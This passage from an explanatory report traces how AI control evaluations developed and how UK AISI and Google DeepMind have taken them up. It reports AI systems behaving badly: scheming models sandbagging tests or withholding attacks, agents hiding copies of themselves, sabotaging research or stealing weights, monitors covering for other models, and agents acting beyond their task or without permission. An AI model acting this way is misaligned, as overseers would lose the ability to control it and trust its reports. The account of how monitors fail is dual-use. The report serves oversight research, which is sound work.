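| ACL-4 | Reason without writing the reasoning down | Retrain the model to use any attack strategy | Monitoring of actions alone, with computer simulation to estimate risk |
| ACL-5 | Outperform all human experts at nearly every mental task | Seek help from superhuman AI | Restrictions on what the model can do, with no assurance that they suffice |

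Korbak presented this as one plausible order of progress and encouraged listeners who expected a different one to work out their own levels. An audience member asked why one would stop reading the model's written reasoning at ACL-4, since even a model that can scheme without writing anything down probably finds it harder. Korbak agreed that this was a good point. His concern was that the agent could use its written reasoning to cooperate with its monitor, but he thought experiments would be needed to determine which danger was greater.

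At the lower levels, developers can build on the human approval and red-teaming that AISI already counts as basic AI control, to which Korbak added restrictions on access. Developers usually release models only slightly more capable than the previous ones, so they can extend the safety case a little at a time. Like Clymer, Korbak expected control evaluations to replace capability tests only gradually. This makes the method much easier to adopt, because a company can start with cheap tests before it has a complete control programme.

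The drawback is that the developer has to put the model at the right level. If it assigns ACL-1 to a model that can already disguise its reasoning, the red team is allowed only to give the model instructions, and the test will underestimate the risk, much as the weak red team did in the illustration. A scheming model would have a reason to sandbag on the capability tests that determine its level, since a lower level would mean an easier test for the safeguards and fewer restrictions afterwards.

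According to Korbak, developers cannot make a control safety case at ACL-5 without research breakthroughs. The red team has to be at least as capable as the model, but human red teams can improve only so far, and AI systems that the developer trusts would be too weak to close the gap. Stronger systems might close it, but they might also be scheming and withhold their best strategies. People wouldn't notice, because they couldn't discover those strategies themselves.

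One listener questioned this argument because AI abilities are uneven, so a red team might start missing strategies long before models surpassed people overall, or might remain useful for some time afterwards. Korbak agreed that the red team wouldn't suddenly go from finding every strategy to finding none, but said it should be more or less exhaustive because any attack strategy it misses is a danger. Another listener, who worked with specialised red-teaming models, suggested that an AI might be very good at spotting attacks but otherwise not very clever. Korbak replied that checking whether an attack works doesn't solve the problem, because some model still has to propose the attack and might withhold it.

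Because a model's abilities can be uneven, developers should be more cautious than the table suggests. A model could be ordinary at most things but superhuman at one kind of attack. The developer might assign it to ACL-3 based on its overall performance, even though the red team was already unable to test the ability that mattered most.

### Is a detailed sketch worth writing?

On 30 January 2025 Redwood Research published Clymer's reflections on helping to write the sketch. He had once thought of a control evaluation as "a magical box" that would take in a red team, safeguards and computing power, and produce a reliable bound on risk. By the end he had little faith in any mechanical process. A developer has to decide how the red team may modify the model, which fake harms resemble real ones and how to turn the results into an estimate of risk. He thought safety cases would always involve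 a fair amount of judgement, because experiments couldn't settle all of these questions.

Clymer also thought that control looked stronger than it was, mostly because the models of the time were "toddler programmers", over which safeguards had a large margin. Once AI systems matched the most talented people and worked far faster, he expected to be very uncertain whether the safeguards would hold. This seriously qualifies the 1% claim, especially coming from a co-author. A developer might be able to calculate the number, but Clymer doubted that anyone should have much confidence in it when the margin was small.

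He also doubted how useful safety cases would be in practice, and considered it increasingly unlikely that they would become an effective form of regulation. He thought developers could easily waste their time "polishing brass on the Titanic", and that many of the possible failures he had analysed for the sketch were unlikely to be a real problem.

According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, who led the 2023 control paper, has argued that safety cases in general harm how people reason and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for this problem, in which the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues respond that a good safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout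 development. That answer is fair for an industry with independent regulators and long experience, but less reassuring when a developer writes its own case shortly before a launch.

Clymer still spent much of his time on safety cases, because he had found no better way to make consistent progress on how to evaluate safety. The work had changed his priorities. Because control is easier when an AI agent has limited time to plan, he came to see it as extremely important to restrict communication between agents and how much of the work each one handles. He also wanted researchers to be able to tell when a situation had become unacceptable, so they would know when to "shout from the rooftops".

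These are good reasons to write a sketch, but they don't show that a company could safely rely on one. Clymer thought that each leading AI company and relevant government institution should have at least one person working through the details, or working closely with someone who was. He didn't think every safety engineer should do this work, which had taken him a long time and arguably raised more questions than it answered. The others could read the published sketch and use what was in it.

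## What have government institutes done with the method?

Clymer wanted every relevant government institution to have at least one person working through control safety cases in detail. The UK AI Security Institute set up a research team dedicated to the subject. By July 2026, a second group at the institute was attacking the monitors that two leading developers use internally.

### From safety cases to a control team

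AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first post on safety cases in 2024. It planned to write sketches of safety cases, bring companies and researchers together to discuss them, and look for flaws in other people's sketches. Control was one of several strands of this work. AISI was working with Redwood Research on control and with Apollo Research on tests of a model's internals, and it had begun collaborating with two leading developers, which it did not name.

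AISI didn't expect confident answers, because nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Researchers even disagreed about whether capable models would try to subvert control measures. AISI thought this disagreement was a reason to start work rather than wait, because a published sketch gives critics something specific to criticise and often prompts new research.

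By 2025 AISI believed that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the means of making them safe, and it announced that it would do and fund more research to close the gap. Of its three teams for this work, Safeguards Analysis dealt with misuse of AI, while Control and Alignment both dealt with the danger that humans lose control of it. AISI wanted alignment research for systems too capable for human auditors to keep in check.

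### The agenda of May 2025

The research agenda that AISI published in May 2025 has a separate section on control. Its problem statement starts from the premise that there is no guarantee about a model's aims. AISI considered control evaluations "necessary" for finding out whether control measures reduce the resulting risk enough. AISI thus endorsed control more strongly than if it had only listed it as a promising topic, though the agenda placed no duty on developers.

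AISI also wrote that developers then had only "minimal" control protocols, its term for planned combinations of control measures. It thought these were arguably enough for the models of the time, but didn't expect them to work against future systems that were far better at subverting them. The agenda's section on control doesn't list the measures or name the companies, so outsiders can't check this judgement. But AISI was well placed to make it because its staff regularly discussed current and planned control measures with leading developers.

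Most of the control team's research concerns internal deployment. A model working inside an AI company may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure that a customer's chatbot lacks. AISI planned to focus on four dangers: theft of a model's weights, theft of other secrets, sabotage of safety research, and copies of a model running inside the company without its oversight.

Developers also use models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced. A government that tested models only when they reached the public would miss this period of internal use. But outsiders can't see inside these companies, so AISI has to rely on their cooperation or build imitations of their systems. AISI's results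 may also not apply to the many agents that customers run elsewhere.

AISI used safety case sketches to decide what to study. Its researchers wrote out the argument a developer would need, looked for claims that nobody could yet support, and turned those gaps into projects. For instance, the January 2025 sketch about leaks depends on a realistic test and a capable red team, and the agenda includes work on both. AISI also intended to sketch how the argument would change for more capable models, partly to see whether control could still work for AI as capable as people.

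A different team, which studies autonomous systems, used sketches for early warnings. It borrowed hazard analysis methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to work out how control might fail, and asked which future abilities would defeat a given safeguard. It could then test new models for those abilities. Capability tests therefore remain useful after a company stops claiming that its models are too weak to do harm, because the tests can show when its safeguards need replacing.

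Researchers who choose their work this way can only find gaps in arguments that somebody has written down, and few people were writing such arguments.

### Test environments and grants

AISI built ControlArena, a set of environments for running control evaluations, and had released a public preview by the time the agenda appeared. On 22 October 2025, AISI introduced ControlArena as a software library meant to make control experiments easy, consistent and repeatable.

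Good environments are hard to build, and AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, part of the research agenda for the Alignment Project funding programme, gives three conditions for them. The legitimate work has to be too hard for weaker models, because otherwise a company could avoid the risk by using a weaker model it trusts. The harmful task shouldn't require any access that the legitimate work doesn't, or the blue team could flag every use of that access. It should also be possible to tell both teams what the harmful tasks might be.

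Shared environments let researchers compare safeguards on the same tasks, and universities and small organisations don't have to build their own imitations of a developer's systems. In December 2025 AISI reported that governments, companies and academics around the world were using its evaluation tools. The claim covered four tools together, including ControlArena, so it is hard to tell how many companies were using ControlArena or whether any had used it before a deployment.

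AISI also funded outside research through its Challenge Fund, which was new in 2025 and offered academics and non-profit organisations grants of up to £200,000 per project. The fund covered AI safety and security broadly, so this figure doesn't show how much the government spent on control.

The Alignment Project funds control research as well as alignment research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes it as one of the programmes the government uses to fund research on potential loss of control. Three of the project's seven control topics cover kinds of harm: failures in which a few actions are enough for people to lose control, sabotage of research, and hidden tampering with the training of other AI systems. The other four cover methods that could help against several kinds of harm, such as mapping the routes to catastrophe and making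 trusted monitors more capable.

AISI thought many of the topics needed teams of three to ten people, and it called for new research groups to take them on. Even two or three such groups would have been a large addition to the field, by the late-2024 estimate of its size, but a £200,000 grant would not support one for long.

Some of the topics also show where control evaluations are weak. Sabotage of research may look just like incompetence, so methods that try to catch obviously guilty actions may miss it. Human reviewers may lose concentration, and they may also be unfamiliar with the code they are reading. AISI suggested studying this by giving people an AI coding tool for their ordinary work, sometimes replacing the AI with a hostile version, and counting how often its sabotage got through.

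### Testing companies' own monitors

In July 2026 UK AISI announced its Control Red Team. The new group is part of the institute's existing red team, which had spent more than two years attacking safeguards against human misuse. It attacks safeguards against harm that AI agents do of their own accord.

By then it had tested internal monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's monitor reads an agent's reasoning after the agent has acted, looking for signs that the agent is deceptively pursuing misaligned aims. Anthropic's checks each action of its internal coding agents before the action takes effect. The red team found several weaknesses in Google DeepMind's monitor and some in every version of Anthropic's that it tested. Anthropic improved its monitor in response and drew on the team's best attacks when testing Mythos Preview.

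This work adversarially tested companies' real safeguards, whereas the 2023 experiments and ControlArena used settings that researchers had built. A government institute also served as an outside red team with no stake in a launch, as the 2024 paper on scheming had suggested.

The tests were narrower than a full control evaluation. The team tested whether a monitor would flag an attack, but not whether the company would then prevent the harm, which depends on what happens to the alert, including how a human reviewer judges it. UK AISI's announcement didn't include a failure rate for either company's monitor. A company could use the results to repair its monitor, but they wouldn't support a claim like the 1% limit in the January 2025 sketch.

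Fourteen months after calling developers' control protocols minimal, AISI reported that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were already running agents under a monitor, and that control safeguards were often the last line of defence. Developers had adopted monitoring quickly, but the red team's results suggest that the monitors themselves still needed improvement.

UK AISI depends on companies for access, and in September 2025 it described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The following October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it wanted to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements on them. A company can therefore refuse a test or put it off until its monitor is ready. But it may be more willing to show an unfinished monitor to a partner than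 to a regulator, and unfinished monitors benefit most from attack.

The wider Red Team has continued to test what models choose to do, which control evaluations don't measure. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than the company's earlier models did. Findings like this strengthen the case for safeguards that don't depend on a model's good behaviour.

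In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' access to the internet, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI took these control measures in response to an incident, and companies may well do the same, whatever they think of control evaluations.

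Two findings from the end of 2026 make the red team's job harder. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the attack policy. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models AISI tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some were weakening faster than they had expected. If this continues, an unchanged monitor that passes with one model may fail with the next. A monitor like Google DeepMind's would become less effective if agents' written reasoning became less informative.

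### Two editions of the Singapore Consensus

Singapore has organised two international meetings on priorities for AI safety research, and the resulting documents show how a wider group of scientists and officials has treated control. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first, on 26 April 2025. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the results on 8 May in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

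Tegmark and colleagues made control one of three main areas of research, but used the word as engineers do, to mean monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where necessary. This includes off-switches and tracking who owns AI chips. Redwood's method has a much smaller place, in a part on very capable systems that may resist their overseers. There they list "AI control" setups that work even when the AI is actively trying to subvert them, and cite the 2023 paper. Somewhat oddly, they put this entry under the heading of using AI systems that don't act on their own to guard those that do.

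This mention is weak evidence that control had persuaded a wider audience, because Shlegeris and staff of the UK institute contributed to the document, which also drew on AISI's research priorities for the Challenge Fund.

The July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, no longer has a separate entry for AI control. It instead cites the 2023 paper in support of two broader aims: monitoring that works when a system tries to evade it, and using people and weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones. The list of contributors no longer includes anyone from Redwood Research. Little can be concluded from these changes, because the control chapter also lost its separate entries on containment and off-switches, and the editors may just have been shortening it.

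The 2026 edition calls monitoring and intervention techniques "nearly ubiquitous" among leading AI systems, though with varying rigour. A year earlier, AISI had described existing practice as "minimal". The two descriptions could both be true, since nearly every developer might monitor its models while few had tested whether the monitoring would withstand a hostile model.

The 2026 edition also includes more about what happens inside AI companies. It describes developers using their most capable models internally first, without external oversight, and increasingly using them to oversee other AI. Nobody has verified that the overseeing models are aligned. The tests that UK AISI described in the same month provided some outside scrutiny, but they covered only two companies, both of which had agreed to take part.

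The contributors also warn about "safetywashing", justifying research as safety work when it brings no net gain in safety. Better methods for overseeing highly capable AI could help developers build systems that humans cannot reliably monitor. The same objection applies to control evaluations, since a successful control argument is a reason to deploy a model that nobody has shown to be trustworthy. The objection is serious if the company would otherwise have held the model back, but if it was going to deploy the model anyway, testing the safeguards makes the deployment safer.

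### The United States, the European Union and shared guidance

It is much harder to tell what other governments' institutes have done with control evaluations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI have jointly tested at least one model, the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks and found it behind the leading closed American models. That result could support an inability argument, but the assessment didn't test safeguards. In October 2026 AISI also named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, as a partner in its work on advanced models. Neither collaboration shows whether the US institute attacks developers' control measures as its British counterpart does.

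The European Union approaches the subject through regulation. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that its code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from developers' internal use of their models. This could give companies a reason to run control evaluations, though they might manage those risks in other ways. Staff of the EU's AI Office contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus, but as individuals, so their contributions don't commit the office to anything in it.

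The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and dozens of governments back, provided much of the framework for the Singapore documents. Both editions link their control chapters to the report's discussion of monitoring and intervention. Governments therefore have a common reference for some of the safeguards that a control evaluation would test. But agreeing that monitoring matters does not commit them to testing monitors by attacking them as a hostile model would.

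Britain, the United States and the EU also belong to an international network of ten members, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026, the network completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluating AI, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A body like this could set common rules for control evaluations, including how much the red team may know and how long it has to attack.

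## How has Google DeepMind's framework treated control evaluations?

There are no common rules yet for control evaluations, so each developer decides what they have to show and what follows if the safeguards fail. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added control evaluations to its safety framework and made one of the framework's thresholds depend on them. The next version, published that September, doesn't contain the term.

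Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated between May 2024 and April 2026. All four use critical capability levels (CCLs), the thresholds at which a model could pose severe risk without mitigation. They differ considerably in how they address a model that might work against its developer.

| Version | Thresholds for misalignment | What the company has to show | Place of control evaluations |
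|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None | Nothing specific to misalignment | None, though future work includes "control mitigations" |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Two, for instrumental reasoning | That the model can't undermine control, or that monitoring would catch it | Validate the monitoring and mark the second threshold |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | The same two, as illustrations | Nothing at these thresholds, but a safety case at the AI research thresholds | Not named |
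| 3.1 (April 2026) | One lower threshold, for stealth and situational awareness | That the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case at the AI research thresholds | Not named |

### From hostile users to hostile models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was about people misusing models. Its autonomy threshold covered models able to acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but even this threshold concerned what someone might do with such a model. The framework mentioned misaligned AI only under future work, where the company wrote that it might need new evaluations and control mitigations against "adversarial AI activity".

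The first version already made some deployments depend on a red team. At one of its higher deployment levels, the company would set a target for how well the safeguards had to hold, and would deploy the model only after showing through red-teaming that they met it. But the red team acted as malicious users, and a control evaluation needs one that acts as the model.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 4 February 2025, added a section on "deceptive alignment", by which the company meant the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The company took no position on how likely this was. It cited the 2023 control paper and thanked Redwood Research, the UK institute, Apollo Research, METR and others for their input.

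### What the test was supposed to decide

Both thresholds in this section concern instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which actions would serve a goal. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The company believed that an automated monitor reading the model's written reasoning would be an effective safeguard at that point. A model reaches the second threshold when the company can't rule out the danger even with monitoring.

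For a model below the first threshold, the company's safety case is an inability argument. Once a model reaches that threshold, the company instead argues that automated monitoring would catch the model's malicious behaviour. This is a control argument, and the company has to validate the monitoring with a control evaluation. If the monitoring can no longer pass that evaluation, the company treats the model as having reached the second threshold. Version 2.0 offers no safeguard for such models and states only that research is under way.

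Failing a control evaluation would therefore have left Google DeepMind without an argument for deployment. The company wrote elsewhere in the framework that it might put deployment or further development on hold if the available mitigations were insufficient. It could also have improved the monitor and tested it again.

The second threshold for instrumental reasoning is unusual because it depends on the monitor and the red team as well as on the model. Google DeepMind's first threshold for AI research, by contrast, was about whether a model could substantially speed up AI progress, perhaps doubling its pace. An advantage of including the monitor is that if a new model's written reasoning became less informative and the monitor began to miss attacks, the model would cross the threshold without anyone having to define a new capability.

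The disadvantage is that a weak red team would keep a model below the threshold. For example, a red team allowed only to instruct the model might never get past the monitor, while one allowed to retrain it might succeed one time in five. The first result would leave the model below the second threshold and the second would probably put it above, although the model and the monitor are the same. Version 2.0 contains no rules for the red team and no pass mark, so the company would have had to choose both when it ran the test, perhaps with a launch approaching.

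The control argument in version 2.0 also covers less than the one Korbak and colleagues had sketched the month before. They counted leaks that got past all the safeguards, including human review, whereas Google DeepMind asked whether monitoring would catch malicious behaviour. A monitor could pass that kind of test even if it raised the alarm an hour after an agent had deleted a database.

Version 2.0 is a hedged promise on the scale of citing, promising, carrying out and relying. The company wrote that its process for misuse "will be applied", but it introduced the part on control evaluations with "Looking forward" and described what "AI developers should" do. It also warned that it might not adopt the framework's protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. But the promise was quite specific, naming the test and what failing it would mean. It was much better evidence of developers'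 interest in control than the passage AISI cited.

If a Gemini model had reached the first threshold while version 2.0 was in force, Google DeepMind would have had to rely on a control evaluation to follow the framework.

### The term disappears

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, does not use the term "control evaluation" and no longer refers to the 2023 paper. It keeps the two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, but the company calls the section containing them "illustrative only" and gives no criteria for accepting or rejecting the risk. Monitoring, previously described as "an effective mitigation", is now "one possible mitigation". The new version also omits the pair of safety cases and the rule about failing the test.

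The document gives no reason for dropping the term. Version 3.0 has a new summary of the conditions under which the company will accept a risk, and one plausible explanation is that this made the company more reluctant to include anything it wasn't sure about. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement of the update that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warranted the most rigorous governance. Leaving out a test that nobody yet knew how to score would fit that aim.

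Version 3.0 is stricter about when the company must review a safety case. It has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. At either threshold, the company has to review a safety case before using the model internally on a large scale. Under version 2.0, it had promised such reviews only before general public release, and only for misuse. This change probably matters more than the loss of a term, since control research is mostly about what models might do inside the companies that build them.

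The safety case may also include something very like a control evaluation. One example of evidence in version 3.0 is a test suggesting that neither outsiders nor "the model in question" could get around the safeguards. But the company may also consider how often its models have misbehaved, and accept weaker safeguards if misalignment seems unlikely, a judgement that control evaluations are meant to avoid relying on. The company thus promises a safety case for large internal deployments, but it could write one without attacking its safeguards as a hostile model would.

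The trigger may also come late, because an agent could have access to sensitive code and the skill to sabotage it well before it had substantially accelerated AI progress. The framework includes alert thresholds that should warn the company before a model reaches a CCL. But these thresholds are based on research ability, and a model may become good at hiding sabotage before it reaches them.

### Arguing from inability instead

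Google DeepMind applied version 3.0 of its framework in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). The model scored substantially below the alert threshold for AI research, so the requirement for an internal safety case did not apply. In tests for misalignment, it solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and the company concluded that it had reached neither illustrative threshold.

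Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, designed these challenges as part of a scheming inability safety case, which Google DeepMind had made public in 2025. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness, meaning that it can reason about itself and its surroundings, and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
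2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The company tested the second step with tasks that require stealth or situational awareness. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support requests and can work faster by breaking rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one test of situational awareness, the model can finish its task only by noticing a restriction in its own settings and changing it. Phuong and colleagues argued that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in a real deployment. None of the leading models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

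According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't capable enough at stealth or situational awareness. This argument rested on the model's limited capabilities, so it didn't depend on a control evaluation.

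In the report, Google DeepMind found 99.98% of the transcripts of the model's reasoning comprehensible and 99.85% informative about its output. These figures are encouraging, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning has to be able to follow it. But they don't measure whether the monitor would catch a model trying to deceive it, and testing that would require a red team.

An outside team examined the inability case in 2026 using methods from established safety engineering (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with limited help from Google DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing the case and for stating its argument unusually clearly, but they could not tell whether it had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was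 only exploratory research. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether the company relied on even its best-developed argument about scheming.

Barrett and colleagues also found important terms undefined. The case is about "severe harm", but the company didn't say how much harm that meant, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear what "internal deployment" covered. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail, and a model that a few researchers use is much less dangerous than one working on all of those products.

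Barrett and colleagues' most serious objection is to the first step of the case. It relies on the assumption that people under Google's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they are doing, and the inference that a model would need the same skill. Barrett and colleagues found only a short analogy in support of this, and they offered two counterexamples that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

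The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both it and the CrowdStrike failure were accidents. Someone planting a fault on purpose would have to conceal it, at least to some extent. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one change can do enormous damage if it reaches the right system and ordinary checks miss it. How much stealth a model needs depends on what it can reach and how closely anyone is checking, so the inability case rests partly on the company's safeguards. Nobody had attacked those safeguards as part of the case, though a control evaluation could have tested them.

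The reviewers also pointed out that the safety case depends on models being weak in some of the abilities that developers want to improve. An agent that understands its surroundings is more useful, so ordinary product work will tend to undermine the case. The reviewers recommended that the company say in advance what behaviour would invalidate the case.

### A lower threshold in 2026

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, combines misalignment and AI research in a single domain. It also introduces tracked capability levels, which sit below the CCLs and cover risks of significant but not severe harm. One covers stealth and situational awareness.

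The definition has almost the same wording as that of the first instrumental reasoning threshold in versions 2.0 and 3.0, but the threshold now carries requirements again. Once a model reaches it, the company has to assess the misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal deployments. If the company judges the risk unacceptable without further safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, it has to add them. Version 3.1 drops the second instrumental reasoning threshold, which a model would have reached when its monitor failed a control evaluation, and does not use the term "control evaluation".

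The new threshold partly fixes the late trigger in version 3.0, because stealth alone is now enough to start an assessment. Version 3.1 also refers to high-risk internal deployments, such as those that build internal security infrastructure or automate AI research, where version 3.0 referred to large ones. This change makes sense for control because one agent with access to security systems could do more damage than a thousand that summarise documents.

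The standard of proof is lower at the new threshold, however. Google DeepMind requires a safety case only at a CCL, so a model at the new threshold needs only a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk left after mitigation. The company can also accept the risk without showing that its safeguards work, if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This is an alignment argument, and it would let the company deploy a model that could evade basic oversight if it judged that the model probably wouldn't do so.

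Classifying this threshold as one for less than severe harm is also odd, because a model reaches it only if the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, called the definition "notably vague" and said it was unclear which evaluations the company would use to decide whether a model had reached the threshold. The stealth tests from the inability case are obvious candidates, but version 3.1 doesn't commit the company to using them. The commentator thought this was arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right, and wanted firmer commitments on when the company would involve outside experts.

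Version 3.1 keeps the earlier promise of a safety case at the AI research thresholds and adds a promise to assess risk sooner. Neither promise requires the company to run a control evaluation.

### The AI Control Roadmap

On 18 June 2026, Google DeepMind separately published its AI Control Roadmap, a plan for securing the agents it uses internally. The accompanying post, *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), describes training models to be safe as the primary defence and control as a further layer in case that training falls short. Google DeepMind treats its agents as possible insider threats, like employees who have access to the building and might turn against the company.

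Seven researchers wrote the roadmap. The first listed is Mary Phuong, who led the work on scheming inability. Two others, Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah, had helped to develop version 2.0 of the framework. The acknowledgements list Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, but not their contributions. Two of the three had co-written the 2023 paper, so the company was still in touch with people who had proposed the method.

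The roadmap adapts a widely used catalogue of human hackers' techniques to AI agents. According to *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), it divides the threats into loss of control, sabotage of work and direct harm. For example, an agent might set up a hidden copy of itself, quietly degrade safety research or steal model weights. Shah told Kahn that an agent could also sabotage work by presenting flawed results persuasively and hiding the flaws. The roadmap describes this as one of the hardest threats to detect.

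Safeguards depend on two separate abilities of the model. Its ability to evade detection determines one of four detection levels, and its ability to carry out an attack determines one of three levels of prevention and response. The company can review an agent's low-risk, reversible actions afterwards, but it has to block something like a major cyberattack before it happens. AISI's control levels, proposed the previous year, put models on a single scale. Two scales make it easier to deal with a model that is poor at hiding but very good at hacking, or the reverse.

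Shah and Flynn gave three measures of how well the system works:

- *Coverage* is the fraction of the agents' activity that the company monitors.
- *Recall* is the fraction of misaligned behaviour that the monitoring catches.
- *Time to response* is how long the company takes to act.

These measures fill some of the gaps in version 2.0, which had no equivalent of coverage or time to response. The measures have to be read together. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity and catches 80% of the misaligned behaviour within that activity. If agents misbehaved at random, the company would catch 76% of all misaligned behaviour. But a hostile agent that knew which 5% was unmonitored would misbehave only there, and the company would catch none of it. Catching an agent also doesn't help much if the agent can complete a theft in ten minutes and the company takes an hour to respond.

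Recall is the hardest to measure, because a company watching real agents can count the misbehaviour it catches but not what it misses. To find out what fraction it misses, it has to plant a known number of attacks. Measuring recall against hostile agents therefore requires a red team and a substituted attack policy, which in effect makes it part of a control evaluation. AISI found later in 2026 that the result also depends heavily on the attacks chosen, so a single figure for recall would mean little without a description of the red team.

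### What is in use

Google DeepMind had built a prototype monitor that reviews the work of coding agents after the fact and passes suspicious cases to people. By June it had analysed a million coding tasks. Shah and Flynn reported that the agents in flagged cases had often misunderstood an instruction or been too eager to achieve the user's goal, and that most cases did not come from hostile intent. The company used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, so that it can respond to problems such as unintended deletion of data.

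Running the monitor on a million real tasks should help the company reduce false alarms and find common failures, but it isn't a control evaluation, because nobody was attacking the monitor. It may be more important for adoption. A company that doubts its models will ever scheme still has good reason to stop them from deleting customers' files, and once it has a monitor to do that, testing the monitor against a hostile agent takes much less work than starting from nothing.

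Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that the company was "pretty far underway" with the roadmap and that some of it was in production, especially access control, detection and monitoring of written reasoning. Flynn also wanted permissions to change with the task, so that an agent might have access to a database for one job and lose it minutes later for another. The roadmap contains about 15 kinds of safeguard, and it isn't clear from Flynn's account how many were in use or how widely.

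The plan has weaknesses under the company's own assumptions. Shah and Flynn compared control to a driving instructor with a second set of pedals, and wrote that the company gives agents permissions based on their verified behaviour. A scheming agent would behave well until it had the permissions it wanted. The company guards against this by continuing to monitor the agent after it has earned them, which makes the plan depend more on the monitor.

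The monitor is also an AI system. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that the arrangement fails if a monitoring model protects another model by not reporting it. Google DeepMind intends to use trusted models as supervisors. A less sophisticated model may be easier to trust, but it may also miss more. A red team can test for both problems if it is allowed to control the monitor as well as the agent, as the hypothetical red team in the 2024 scheming paper was.

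Shah and Flynn wrote that breaking attacks down into smaller techniques lets the company safely run drills to test whether its defences hold. Such drills would count as carrying out control evaluations if the attackers behaved as a hostile agent would, but the post gives no results from any drills. The clearest example of an attack on the company's safeguards is the UK institute's tests of the company's internal monitor. By the four degrees, the roadmap is a promise, though the company has also deployed control measures. Nothing in the post or the interviews links a decision about an agent to the result of an attack.

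The roadmap also has no formal place in the company's safety policy. Google DeepMind labelled it version 0.1 and, according to Kahn, hopes to add it to the Frontier Safety Framework once it matures. Meanwhile, control has become part of the company's reporting on a release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section called "AI Control" in its chapter on mitigations, alongside model training and account enforcement. The assessment under the framework is in a separate chapter.

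To add the roadmap to its framework, Google DeepMind would have to decide how strong the red team must be, how many attacks the monitor may miss, and whether it must stop using a model whose monitor falls short. It left these questions open in February 2025.

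## What part does control evidence play in Anthropic's risk reports?

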